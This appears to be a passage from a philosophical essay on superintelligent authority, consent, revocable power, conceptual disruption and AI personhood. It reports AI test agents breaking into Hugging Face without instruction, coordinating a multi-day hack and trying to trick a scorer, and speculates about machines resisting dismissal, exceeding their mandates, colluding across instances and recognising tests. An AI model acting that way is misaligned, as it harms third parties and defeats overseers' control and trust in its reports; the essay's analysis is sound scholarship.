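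| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Reformers added safeguards but left many old weaknesses | Structural failure open to better design |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability and would remain however engineers built the machine. He thinks institutional design could help with two of the four failures, which resemble problems governments already know how to think about. Putting one machine in charge creates a single point of failure, but several machines could check one another. An independent body could enforce limits on the machine's mandate.

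Legitimacy and non-domination are harder because it is unclear what would count as achieving them. Political theory has no account of how to justify a decision to people who could never understand the justification, or of how people could control an agent far more capable than they are. Citizens can replace an official who dominates them or rewrite the official's mandate, but neither remedy would remove the gap in ability between people and such an agent.

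Rost also observes that the usual checks would fail together. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but its governor must answer questions in parliament and can lose the job. With a superintelligence, each of these checks would depend on overseers who could not evaluate its work. It is therefore odd that he counts accountability among the failures that technical progress might fix, though he concedes that this classification may understate the problem.

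A reader might object that Rost took his requirements from democratic theory, so a superhuman authority was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions got mixed results, which a rigged test would not have produced. His reply shows that the requirements can distinguish between human institutions, but not that an agent far more capable than humans could meet them.

The case against Rost's central claim starts from institutions people already accept. Few citizens could follow a central bank's economic models or a long judgment in patent law, yet most people do not think this makes banks and courts illegitimate. Rost answers that a diligent reader could in principle work through a 200-page judgment, because judge and reader have the same sort of mind, but hardly anyone does. People rely on lawyers, rival parties and journalists to object if the reasoning is bad. Legitimacy seems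 to depend on whether somebody independent of the court can check its work, and similar minds are only one way to make that possible. A separate program checked the Riemann proof, for example. Rost's conclusion is therefore most convincing for decisions that no independent person or machine can assess, but a superintelligence might make many decisions that one could assess.

He also exaggerates when he calls the assumption unstated, since Hobbes and Hume both discussed rough equality openly.

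### Checks, limits and consent

A government that wants independent checks on a machine's decisions could appoint specialists to examine them and explain them to the public. Danaher objects that this would replace rule by algorithm with rule by the few people who understand it. He grants that citizens already defer to experts, but calls this a compromise they should escape if they can. The compromise is tolerable while experts can contradict one another in public and lose their posts, so his objection does not rule out using specialists to examine a merely opaque system. If humans could not understand the machine's plan, however, the specialists could check only the machine's explanation of it. The government could test the specialists by planting faults in trial plans and counting how many they caught. But humans would have devised those faults, so specialists who caught them might still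 miss the mistakes of a much better planner.

Another reply, which Rost suggests, is to restrict the machine to areas where people can judge the results. In the numerical example, this means 75 correct decisions instead of 95. He expects pressure to loosen any such limit. Legislatures impressed by the machine's results would give it more to do. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people would approve afterwards because its actions had worked. Most problems also cross the boundaries between areas. A water plan, for example, affects farming, energy and housing.

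The European Union shows how weak a limit on authority can be, even when the authority is human and those objecting understand its proposals. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a draft law on the right to collective action, arguing that the EU should not regulate the matter. Theirs were the first objections numerous enough to force a review. The European Commission withdrew the draft, but said it did so because the law lacked support among governments, not because it accepted the objections.

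People might accept a machine whose reasons they could not follow if they could always take its power back. Rome gave its dictators full authority for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. His community expected him to step down and could punish him if he did not, but a superintelligence might not belong to such a community. Rost sees a few ways it might accept dismissal. Engineers might give it values that included accepting correction, or build constraints it could not escape, but nobody has shown how to do either for a system that capable. It might also conclude that keeping human trust was worthwhile.

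Even a machine that did not resist dismissal might be hard to dismiss. After thirty years of its contracts, the engineers who knew how to run the waterworks without it would have retired. A government that wanted to be able to revoke the machine's authority would need to keep people practised in doing its work, for example by having them run part of the network without it each year. It could also let that authority expire automatically unless parliament renewed it, so that nobody had to prove a fault to end it. These measures would partly answer Pettit's objection, and they would work whether or not anyone understood the machine's reasoning.

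Finally, a government could ask for consent before switching the machine on, so that the machine could not influence the vote. Voters would be judging a machine with no track record, partly on behalf of people not yet born. According to Kirby, Raz thought consent could make an authority legitimate only if it nearly qualified without consent. Consent would do little to satisfy Pettit, because people who agree to have a master are still under that master's power.

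Estlund gives consent a larger role, but he doesn't rely on actual consent, because most people have never agreed to their government. He argues that if it would have been wrong to refuse an authority, people must obey it as if they had agreed, and he calls this *normative consent*. In his example, refusing to accept a jury system would be wrong largely because people can agree, from every qualified point of view, that juries tend to get things right. Citizens who could check only a machine's easy decisions would have no such assurance about its hard ones, so they could refuse to let it make the hard ones without doing anything wrong, even if the machine could prevent a famine.

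## What public debate loses when its concepts do not fit

Citizens who refuse to give a machine authority need to agree roughly on what they are refusing. The words "tool", "adviser" and "person" each only partly fitted the water-planning system. Philosophers of technology have tried to classify the ways concepts fail to fit, because a misleading concept can do as much harm as a missing one and is harder to notice.

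### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) distinguishes three kinds of conceptual disruption, including gaps and overlaps. A *gap* exists when people have no concept for describing or judging something new, such as the moral status of intelligent robots. The usual models for moral status are reflective adults, who can act rightly or wrongly, and sentient animals, which can suffer. A robot that plans but feels nothing resembles neither. An *overlap* exists when several concepts seem to apply and nobody is sure which is best. For example, people who meet a social robot perceive it as somehow alive while knowing that it is not.

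In a *misalignment*, a concept seems to fit, but using it conflicts with its users' values. Hopster et al. cite Joanna Bryson's worry that people will readily extend moral concern to humanlike robots and that this will disrupt the rest of their moral system. For a superhuman machine, the Emirati word "adviser" may be a better example. It fits a system that never gives commands, but people who value their ministers' own judgement would not want a word that hides the loss of that judgement.

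Disruption also depends on the concepts people start with. Hopster et al. point out that legal rights for a river disrupt Western ideas of personhood more than Māori ones.

Other philosophers reject this scheme's definition of disruption as a challenge to a concept's meaning. Astronomers needed a word for planets around other stars because "planet" applied only to bodies that orbit the sun. They coined "exoplanet" without questioning any existing concept. The critics therefore define disruption as an interruption in the normal working of concepts. They also replace overlaps with *conflicts*, because "brown" and "dog" overlap on brown dogs without causing trouble.

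The mechanical ventilator created a conflict in how doctors defined death. They had counted people as dead if they could not breathe unaided and as alive if their hearts were beating, and some patients now met both conditions. Redefining death by the loss of brain activity removed the conflict, but doctors had no label for a patient with a beating heart and no brain activity, so the term "brain death" came into use.

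On this rival account, a disruption can affect one concept, a cluster of related concepts or a whole conceptual scheme. Its severity depends on how urgently people need a change. A new kind of object that lacks a name is a mild case. In a moderate case, people can manage for a while by combining existing concepts. In a severe case, they can't, because the available concepts contradict each other, as "alive" and "dead" do. A machine that qualified as both a person and somebody's property would probably be a severe case, and the disruption would spread to the concepts of responsibility and punishment. The account leaves misalignments for later work, so it does not cover the problem with "adviser".

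### Arguments at cross purposes

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. That is fewer than two definitions per term on average, so having many words for similar things may be as much of a problem as having many meanings for one word. For example, people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. Some of the terms describe a system's form, while others describe the route to building it, its effects on society or its dangerous abilities.

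"Superintelligence" has the opposite problem. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports that the economist Glen Weyl applies the word to collective systems, and so thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI", according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Weyl's claim that superintelligence already exists would not contradict Sanders, because Sanders is talking about AI and Weyl is talking about collective systems.

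In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing such cases by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Weyl and Sanders could ask whether a company should be free to build a machine that outperforms experts in nearly every field. They might disagree about that too, but they would be discussing the same question.

Differences in how professions define AI add to the confusion. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites research showing that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by humanlike performance. The researchers behind this finding suggested that the difference might lead policymakers to focus on future threats. Which country seems "ahead" also depends partly on what counts as AI research.

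In law, a bad definition can defeat the purpose of a rule. American export controls in the 1990s covered "high-performance computers", initially defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from rivals. A law that defined superintelligence by a score on a present-day test could go out of date in the same way. Courts in many countries also read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge might give "frontier AI" a meaning the law's drafters never intended.

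### Whether metaphors decide policy

Metaphors might influence policy even when no one writes them into law. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave students a short report on crime in a fictional city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but both gave the same statistics. More than 70% of the "beast" group proposed stronger enforcement, compared with about 55% of the "virus" group, who were more likely to suggest social reforms. Almost all the students said the statistics had influenced them most, and only about 3% mentioned the metaphor.

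Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the test in four experiments in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor and asked people for their preferences before as well as after reading. The choice of metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky answered in 2015 that the public had come to see some of the proposed policies differently since their first studies. They reported that the effect returned once they allowed for this.

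The effect is probably modest, since it depends so much on how researchers classify the answers. The experiments also used one word in one short text, whereas people in a public debate repeat their metaphors for years and attack each other's. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that calling competition over AI an "arms race" changes many minds by itself, although the phrase does make a pause sound like surrender. The export controls are a clearer case of words affecting policy.

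### What to call the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. The words people used to describe this often suggested who was to blame.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in a "security incident" and said that its models had been "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. The word "incident" does not imply that anyone caused it, and "hyperfocused" makes the models' behavior sound like too much diligence. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and "dangerous actions that no human directed". This was franker about the danger, but it placed OpenAI among those receiving the warning, although the same statement acknowledged that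 humans had chosen the test and reduced the safeguards.

The research organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) refers to a "hacking incident" in which agents "coordinated a multi-day hack". In the same report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote of efforts to "trick the scorer". The verbs "coordinated" and "trick" attribute plans and deception to the agents, which is reasonable if being an agent requires only goals and some representation of one's surroundings, but they do not settle who should answer for the agents' behaviour.

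Journalists disagreed about both the agents and the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Fortune (2026) claimed in a heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". This claim became harder to defend in August, when OpenAI published reasoning in which an agent called an action against Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized". This does not prove that the agent understood those words, but it makes simple ignorance a poor explanation.

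The programmer Simon Willison used another phrase that month in the title of a post, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). An attack is normally deliberate and an accident is not, so "accidental attack" contains a conflict like the one over ventilator patients. The phrase makes sense if the agents attacked on purpose and OpenAI did not intend them to.

In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, Senator Josh Hawley accused the agents of "autonomous collusion" and OpenAI of letting the tests continue although it knew of the agents' "rogue behavior". He cited METR's assessment, which had not determined when OpenAI found out. At a hearing described in Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), Hawley suggested a simple rule for developers: "if you break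 it, you pay for it".

California's attorney general sued, alleging that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without adequate supervision and then hid information from the public. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected this description but called the incident a complete mistake.

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to any talk of rogue agents. They argue that investigators who focus on how models behave, rather than on how managers designed and ran the tests, "risk building the company's defense for it".

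Hawley's letter shows that a person can call agents rogue and still blame their developer. Whether the word "rogue" protects a company depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, which also covers tigers, OpenAI would have to pay even if it had taken every precaution. Under negligence, the injured party must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a jury that thought the agents were uncontrollable might excuse the company. Nguyen and colleagues' worry is therefore more serious for a claim of inadequate supervision than for a claim under Hawley's rule.

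Calling the agents merely a product also causes a problem, because it discourages people from asking why the agents cooperated, which engineers need to know to prevent a repeat. People can call the agents a product and also describe them as planning and deceiving. The law already makes employers pay for some of the harm done by employees who plan and deceive.

### Harms that have no name

People could recognise the damage caused by the Hugging Face break-in, but a harm can be harder to recognise when it has no name. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept molesting her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted term for what had happened, so she gave personal reasons for leaving, and officials rejected her claim. In 1975, she and other women settled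 on the phrase "sexual harassment", which let them describe their separate experiences as one kind of wrong.

A superintelligent adviser could harm citizens in ways that are hard to describe. If ministers adopted all its plans, a citizen would keep her vote and might have better water, but her vote would no longer affect the most important decisions. She could not point to a broken law or a dishonest official. Pettit's "domination" covers part of her loss if nobody can control the machine. It does not cover the possibility, similar to one Lear raised about the Crow, that voting itself might lose its former meaning.

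### Values that refer to missing things

A better understanding of the world can also make it unclear what people's values refer to. Peter de Blanc described this problem for machines in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Designers may define a planning machine's goal in terms of its model of the world. If the machine then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer refer to anything, which de Blanc called an *ontological crisis*.

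Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) gives the example of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model that contains coins and furniture. A prankster replaces this with a model based on particle physics. The new model is more accurate but does not include coins, so the robot's goal no longer determines what it should do.

De Blanc suggested matching the states in the new model to those in the old one by how they respond to the machine's actions, then carrying the old values over in proportion. Suppose the old model contains only a full reservoir, worth 10, and an empty one, worth 0. If a state in the new model corresponds 70% to "full" and 30% to "empty", its value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. This gives every new state a value, but not necessarily the one the designers would have wanted. A reservoir of poisoned water might respond to every pump and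 valve just as a full one does, and the old model could not represent the poison.

Dai worried that humans face the same problem and have no reliable method for solving it. Someone who has built a life around obeying God and then stops believing usually keeps some values and drops others, often without being able to say why, instead of freezing like the robot.

A superintelligence could set off such a crisis for a whole society, for example by making discoveries that convince people that nothing in the brain matches what they mean by a free choice. Some might decide that consent had never mattered. Others might use the word for the nearest equivalent in the new science. Both groups would still talk about "consent" in debates over who should rule, but the word would no longer stand for a value they shared.

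A better theory does not always make people give up an older concept. Physicists still believe that coins exist, because they know that a coin is an arrangement of particles. People could similarly keep their idea of a choice if they found something in the brain that did most of what they expect a choice to do.

### Religious reasons in political argument

Some people turn to religion because secular ideas seem inadequate. In an August 2026 essay quoted by the National Catholic Reporter, Bill Gates wrote that religious leaders could help people preserve their humanity when "machines can out-think us". Rawls's requirement of public reason might seem to exclude such help.

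Rawls relaxed this requirement in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). Under his proviso, citizens may offer religious reasons in politics at any time, as long as they eventually give public reasons sufficient to support the same policy. Habermas, in *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006), would let ordinary citizens argue in religious terms alone, but parliaments, courts and ministries could use religious arguments only after someone had translated them into generally accessible language. He expected nonbelievers to help with the translation, because they might lack insights that religious traditions contain. For example, he said secular thinkers had translated the belief that God made humans in his image into the equal dignity of all people.

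Responses to Pope Leo's encyclical on AI show how much such a translation can leave out. The American congressman Ro Khanna asked the heads of eight technology companies how they would align their products with it. He credited the pope with an ethical framework based on "human dignity and equality", which is already close to Habermas's translation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also praised the pope for saying AI must serve human dignity. He then argued against giving governments sweeping power over AI, because they might use it to censor and watch their citizens.

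Khanna and Sacks could accept the same phrase because it resolved so little of their disagreement. Catholic doctrine bases dignity on being made in God's image, which excludes machines, whereas Kant's account might include them. The translation therefore omits the part of the doctrine most relevant to what people would owe a superintelligence.

ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*, a guide by a Catholic analyst, provides a second case. The pope objects to a future in which people live on state payments instead of working, because he sees work as a continuation of God's creation. The analyst suggests another reason to object, which is that workers whom nobody needs have little power to resist oppression. A secular legislator could use the analyst's reason, and it would meet Rawls's standard. But if people had some other source of power, such as owning the machines, the analyst's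 reason would lose its force and the pope's would still apply.

The investor Peter Thiel used religious ideas to argue in the opposite direction. In autumn 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. Newspapers that obtained recordings reported that he expected such a figure to gain power by promising to save people from catastrophe, including one caused by AI. He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples. When Pope Leo called for AI regulation, Thiel said the pope was acting as a "Chinese communist agent".

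Rawls would not object to the lectures, because he applied public reason to official politics and not to private gatherings. If Thiel asked Congress to reject a worldwide AI regulator, he would owe it a public reason. He could argue that a body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Legislators could weigh that danger against the danger from AI and look for ways to limit the regulator's power. Weighing the prophecy is much harder, because a deceiver would also make convincing promises of safety. In this case, translating the prophecy into a public reason may improve the debate by replacing a suspicion that no evidence could remove with a risk that people can assess.

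### The case for vague words, and against "superintelligence"

A vague concept is sometimes more useful than a precise one. Hopster et al. grant that ambiguity lets people adapt a concept to different settings, and that some concepts, such as human nature, have always been contested. Vagueness can also make agreement possible. When UNESCO consulted thinkers from several traditions about human rights in 1947, the French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that they could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights the next year. Its drafters might never have finished if they had needed to agree first on the source of human dignity.

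After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name suggests talks about machines that surpass people, while the Chinese one could also cover everyday commercial AI. The two governments still planned another exchange by November, but the difference would cause more trouble if they signed a treaty and had to decide whether it covered a particular system.

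A more hostile objection is that people should talk about superintelligence less. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan argues that such talk turns questions about corporate accountability and workers' rights into "abstract philosophical puzzles about consciousness and control". He observes that the executives who warn most loudly about godlike machines are also racing to build them, and that the warnings make the executives look indispensable. He also criticises the word "alignment" for presenting the problem as technical and leaving out who should decide what machines are for. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Carvalho agrees that fears of "malicious superintelligence" have overshadowed political and economic dangers.

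O'Sullivan is right about the executives' interests, but their warnings can be true even if they are self-serving. One of his examples of misplaced political energy, an American executive order that set its strictest requirements for the largest models, was no longer in force when he wrote because Trump had revoked it in January 2025. After the Hugging Face break-in, people talked more about rogue machines and also demanded more corporate accountability, sometimes in the same letter.

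Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public concern, but O'Sullivan's complaint is mainly about where governments and funders put their money and time.

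## Proposals for new categories

When a new machine does not fit people's concepts, they can avoid the troublesome words, as O'Sullivan wants them to do with "superintelligence", or they can change the concepts. Philosophers call deliberately revising concepts *conceptual engineering*. Lawyers and AI companies now do it too, mostly without using the name.

### Improving a concept or keeping it working

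Most conceptual engineers say they want to improve concepts. The philosopher Kate Manne, for example, proposed a better concept for the word "misogyny". Hopster and Löhr (2023) argue in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* that people who respond to a new technology usually want what the paper calls *adaptation* instead, which means changing a set of concepts so that it keeps doing its job. For example, the term "brain death" helped doctors who had been confused by patients on ventilators, but it left them no better off than before ventilators existed.

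Adaptation can also mean defending an old concept. Hopster and Löhr discuss robots that companies might sell as romantic partners. On one view, a robot loves if it speaks and behaves like a lover, while on another, love also requires the right emotions and intentions. Robot makers would benefit from the first view, so Hopster and Löhr expect it to spread if the industry is left to itself. Anyone who prefers the second will have to argue for it, even though most people already hold it.

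Judging an adaptation of a concept requires knowing what the concept was for, and "person" has had several uses. People use it to identify whom they must not harm, whom they can blame and who can sign a contract. One word was usually enough because a competent adult qualifies on every count, but a machine might qualify on only one.

### Rights and duties in separate packages

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community assigns because doing so is useful. They propose assigning these separately to AIs. A community could make an AI liable to penalties without giving it a vote, just as it can let someone use a piece of land but not sell it. The AI must, however, be *addressable*, meaning that people can identify it, communicate with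 it and make it face consequences.

Leibo and colleagues' main example is a program that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, and it keeps running for years with nobody in charge. Then it harms someone, and a court can find no responsible person. The researchers propose treating the program somewhat as maritime law treats a ship, which a court can seize when its owners are out of reach.

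For this to work, the program would have to register before doing business. A registrar would give it a permanent identity and might demand a deposit. Companies that supply the large language models these programs run on would refuse to serve any program without a valid registration. If the program caused harm, a court could take the deposit and cancel the registration, and other registered programs would have to stop dealing with it or risk penalties themselves.

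Copying threatens the whole scheme, because a program can start a copy of itself under a new name. Suppose a program has deposited $1 million and can make $3 million from a fraud. If it passes the $3 million to a copy, it loses only the deposit, so the fraud yields a net $2 million even if the court always catches the original. Leibo and colleagues would therefore record which program created which, and might allow a penalised program's successors to operate only on probation. They also sketch an alternative based on Confucian role ethics, in which a program's identity consists of its relationships, such as who supervises it and which organisation it belongs to. Supervisors and colleagues would share its penalties, which would give them a reason to watch it. A banned program could start again only if another organisation were willing to take the risk.

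A simpler rule would require every AI to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues reply that sponsors could escape liability by saying they did not foresee the AI's decision, and that sponsors can die or hide behind shell companies. Strict liability would make sponsors responsible even for decisions they did not foresee. Suppliers who could turn away an unregistered program could also turn away one whose sponsor had died. Ownerless programs are therefore a better reason to control access to models than to grant personhood.

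Their case is stronger for an ownerless AI that people have come to rely on, such as one that settles disputes or directs a supply chain. Shutting it down for lack of a sponsor would hurt its users. But their reliance makes the AI hard to punish. If the water-planning system had outlived its owner, a court that cancelled its registration might have left the country without water.

Leibo and colleagues apply the same approach to rights. They imagine a community whose AI has taught its children and preserved its language for generations. The members might come to regard the AI as an ancestor and protect it from deletion, whether or not it could feel anything. Leibo and colleagues generally set aside questions about consciousness unless the answer would make a practical difference. This lets a court assign liability without settling what a mind is. It works less well for welfare, because the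 answer would matter a great deal to a machine that can suffer. They also reject any theory that declares most people immoral, a standard that would have ruled out an abolitionist's theory in a society that overwhelmingly accepted slavery.

### Duties without personhood

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, uses an example to show that AI agents could do things that would be unlawful if a human did them. A human founder has a team of agents start a company without supervision. One copies data from websites, another searches patents for ideas, and a third writes glowing forecasts for investors. It is hard to say that the agents broke any existing law. The Institute for Law & AI compares telling AIs to follow the law to telling cows to follow it, since no law currently applies to either.

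*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new category, the *legal actor*, for something that has legal duties without being a person. A legal actor need not have any rights. Developers would build AI agents to refuse unlawful instructions, so that nobody could use one as an "AI henchman". There would be penalties if an agent broke the law anyway.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) doubts that developers can build in obedience so directly. Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from training, and nobody can reduce that behaviour to a list of fixed rules. Developers can still train a system to respect the law and test the result, but passing the tests would be weaker evidence that the system respects the law if it were clever enough to recognise them.

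Perfect obedience to the law might not be enough either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when humans perform them but harmful when AI performs them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, a farmer can usually buy a neighbour's water rights without endangering anyone, but a machine might legally buy the rights of every farmer in a valley in one afternoon. Kolt adds that AI systems will increasingly help write and interpret the law. A law-abiding machine could then free itself from a duty by persuading a legislature to repeal it.

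Duties without rights also have an ugly precedent in slavery. Leibo and colleagues note that legal systems treated escaped slaves as persons of a sort to hold them responsible for their actions. This precedent is not a reason to reject the proposal if machines have no moral status, but any machines that do would have to obey laws that gave them no protection.

### Gunkel's objection to persons and things

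The American philosopher David Gunkel thinks the division between persons and things is itself a mistake. In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he traces the division to Roman law and argues that robots fit neither side. He also objects to a middle category modelled on slavery. He draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we have to respond to others before we know what they are. On this view, a robot's moral standing depends on how people relate to it rather than on its inner properties. Puzio's *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* similarly treats agency as something that arises in networks of humans and other things.

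Gunkel's approach avoids having to prove that a machine is conscious. But his criticism of the old categories does not give a judge a rule for deciding whether an owner may delete a robot. The approach also favours machines that are good at getting a response from people. People might give Diella more consideration, because of its face and folk costume, than a silent program that could actually suffer. A far more capable machine could present whatever face worked best on each person.

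### How many AIs there are

A registry can name an AI only if someone has decided what the name refers to. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the British computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues recommended thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They gave the example of a game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it and then reveals it. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. It had never settled on an object, so its claim to have thought of one was part of the role.

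In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan asked how consciousness, if it were possible at all, might work in something that has no body and exists in fragments across many conversations. He found that ordinary language could barely describe it, and reached a view close to the Buddhist idea of emptiness, according to which no self exists independently.

In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compared AIs to Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah with about 47,000 trunks and a single root system. Whether Pando counts as one tree or thousands depends on why someone is counting. With an AI, the individual could be the *model*, the set of trained numbers that a company stores; an *instance*, one running copy in one conversation; or a *character*, the personality that users talk to.

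Suppose one model plays two characters, a legal adviser and a tutor, in a million conversations at once. In one conversation, the adviser helps commit fraud.

| What counts as an individual | How many there are | What would end one | Who committed the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Deleting every copy of the model | The model behind all million conversations |
| Instance | 1,000,000 | Closing a conversation | One instance, which may already have ended |
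| Character | 2 | Nobody running that character any more | The adviser, but not the tutor |

If each individual had a vote, this AI would have one vote, two or a million, depending on what counts as an individual. If each had a right to life, closing a browser tab might or might not be a killing. Blame is also hard to assign. A single instance is the easiest unit to punish, but deleting it would achieve little because the model could do the same thing in the next conversation. Retraining the model would also change the tutor, which had done nothing wrong.

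Leibo and colleagues describe an online community whose members have romantic relationships with AI companions. A companion's personality depends on both the record of past chats and the model that processes it. When a company replaces the model, the same record can produce noticeably different replies. A user may then feel that someone has died, while the company may think it has merely improved a product.

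Kulveit warned against assuming that AIs are individuals in the way humans are. An instance that identified with every other instance of its model might help them when it should report them. A superintelligence could also exploit uncertainty about what counts as one AI. It might count itself as a million voters in an election but as a single owner when it bought land, and blame an instance that no longer existed when something went wrong. Legislators could limit this by deciding in advance what counts as one agent for each purpose. Shulman and Bostrom's proposal that copies share a vote would do this for elections.

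### Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to think and behave. Kolt quotes a passage that refers to building nonhuman beings that may one day match or surpass people's abilities. The constitution describes Claude as a new kind of entity that need not understand itself through humans, fictional robots or earlier chatbots. It encourages Claude to consider afresh what memory or continuity means for something that can run as many copies. Anthropic says it does not know whether Claude has moral status.

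Unlike the other proposals, the constitution can change what it classifies, because Anthropic uses it to train Claude. If the training works, Claude will see itself roughly as the document describes it. Claude's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the description is correct, as the constitution acknowledges.

Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it has a financial interest in how Claude is described. Customers may find a new kind of entity more attractive than a program, and the label commits the company to less than "person" would, since a person could presumably refuse to work for it. But calling Claude a "tool" would have cost the company least, and Anthropic has promised to preserve the models it has released, which costs money. Anthropic concedes in its constitution for Claude that a wiser civilisation would develop AI with less commercial pressure.

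That concession is frank, but Anthropic is still Claude's maker, owner and main interpreter. The law gives Claude no disinterested representative like the one the Privy Council wanted for the family deity in Calcutta. Calling Claude "a new kind of entity" also leaves most practical questions open, including who would be to blame if Claude did serious harm.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

The categories so far place machines in relation to humans. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Nick Bostrom considered agents that might be more powerful than either. He used the term *cosmic host* for the entity, or group of entities, whose preferences matter most on the largest scale. Possible members include superintelligences that other civilisations have built, beings who run our world as a computer simulation, and God. They might share norms, and some could have reached agreement without contact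 if each could work out what the others would accept.

Bostrom argued that humans may therefore have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects these norms and becomes a good "cosmic citizen". He thought it might be selfish or arrogant to insist that human norms prevail whatever the consequences, because we would be newcomers and far weaker than the host.

This idea could give a superintelligence a reason for restraint even if it had nothing to fear from people. If it suspected it had stronger neighbours, it would be in a similar position to Hobbes's fool, who has to worry about what his neighbours will do if he breaks his promises.

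Nobody knows what the host wants, or whether it exists. Denis Diderot made a similar objection to Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in the Christian God, saying that an imam could reason the same way. The host might reward kindness to weaker species, or it might want them out of the way. Bostrom presented his case tentatively and recommended humility, which is fair advice for philosophers but could be dangerous for government ministers. If a machine told them that cosmic norms required it to flood a valley, they could no more check this than they could check somebody else's revelation. Even if the norms were real, the host's power would not make them just, unless Hobbes was right that irresistible power gives a right to rule.

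### The case against calling machines agents

Facal (2026) observes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that engineers now routinely speak of "autonomous agents" and "conversational agents". Some philosophers want them to stop, including Eloïse Soulier, who opposed extending the concept in *Should we speak of machine agency?* (2026). Her University of Hamburg staff page lists the paper among her work on how conceptual choices shape the digital world people live in.

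*Agents Without Agency* argues that agency exists in relationships in which people hold one another to account, not in a person or model alone. If so, engineers cannot give a model more agency just by letting it run longer without supervision. Hipólito (2026) argues that the label "agentic AI" hides the human choices and institutional incentives behind what a system does.

Hopster and Löhr discuss a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and described them as "digital minds". Critics replied that such language attributed agency to the products and drew attention away from the companies that built them. Hopster and Löhr see this criticism as a reason to keep a human-centred concept of agency, so that developers remain accountable.

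Their argument is persuasive about blame, but people also use the concept of an agent to predict and explain behaviour, as engineers had to do after the attack on Hugging Face. People can keep the word "agent" if they stop using it to decide who should be held liable.

Several philosophers use separate terms to mark the difference. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* uses "artificial agency" for behaviour that looks goal-directed, and "delegated agency" when humans have authorised and limited that behaviour for some purpose. It reserves "moral agency" for those who understand norms and can answer for their actions, and places responsibility on the people who design the system and delegate to it. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) starts from a less demanding view, that agency depends only on what something can do. It still argues that a moral agent must be something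 people can hold responsible, and that AI systems do not meet this condition.

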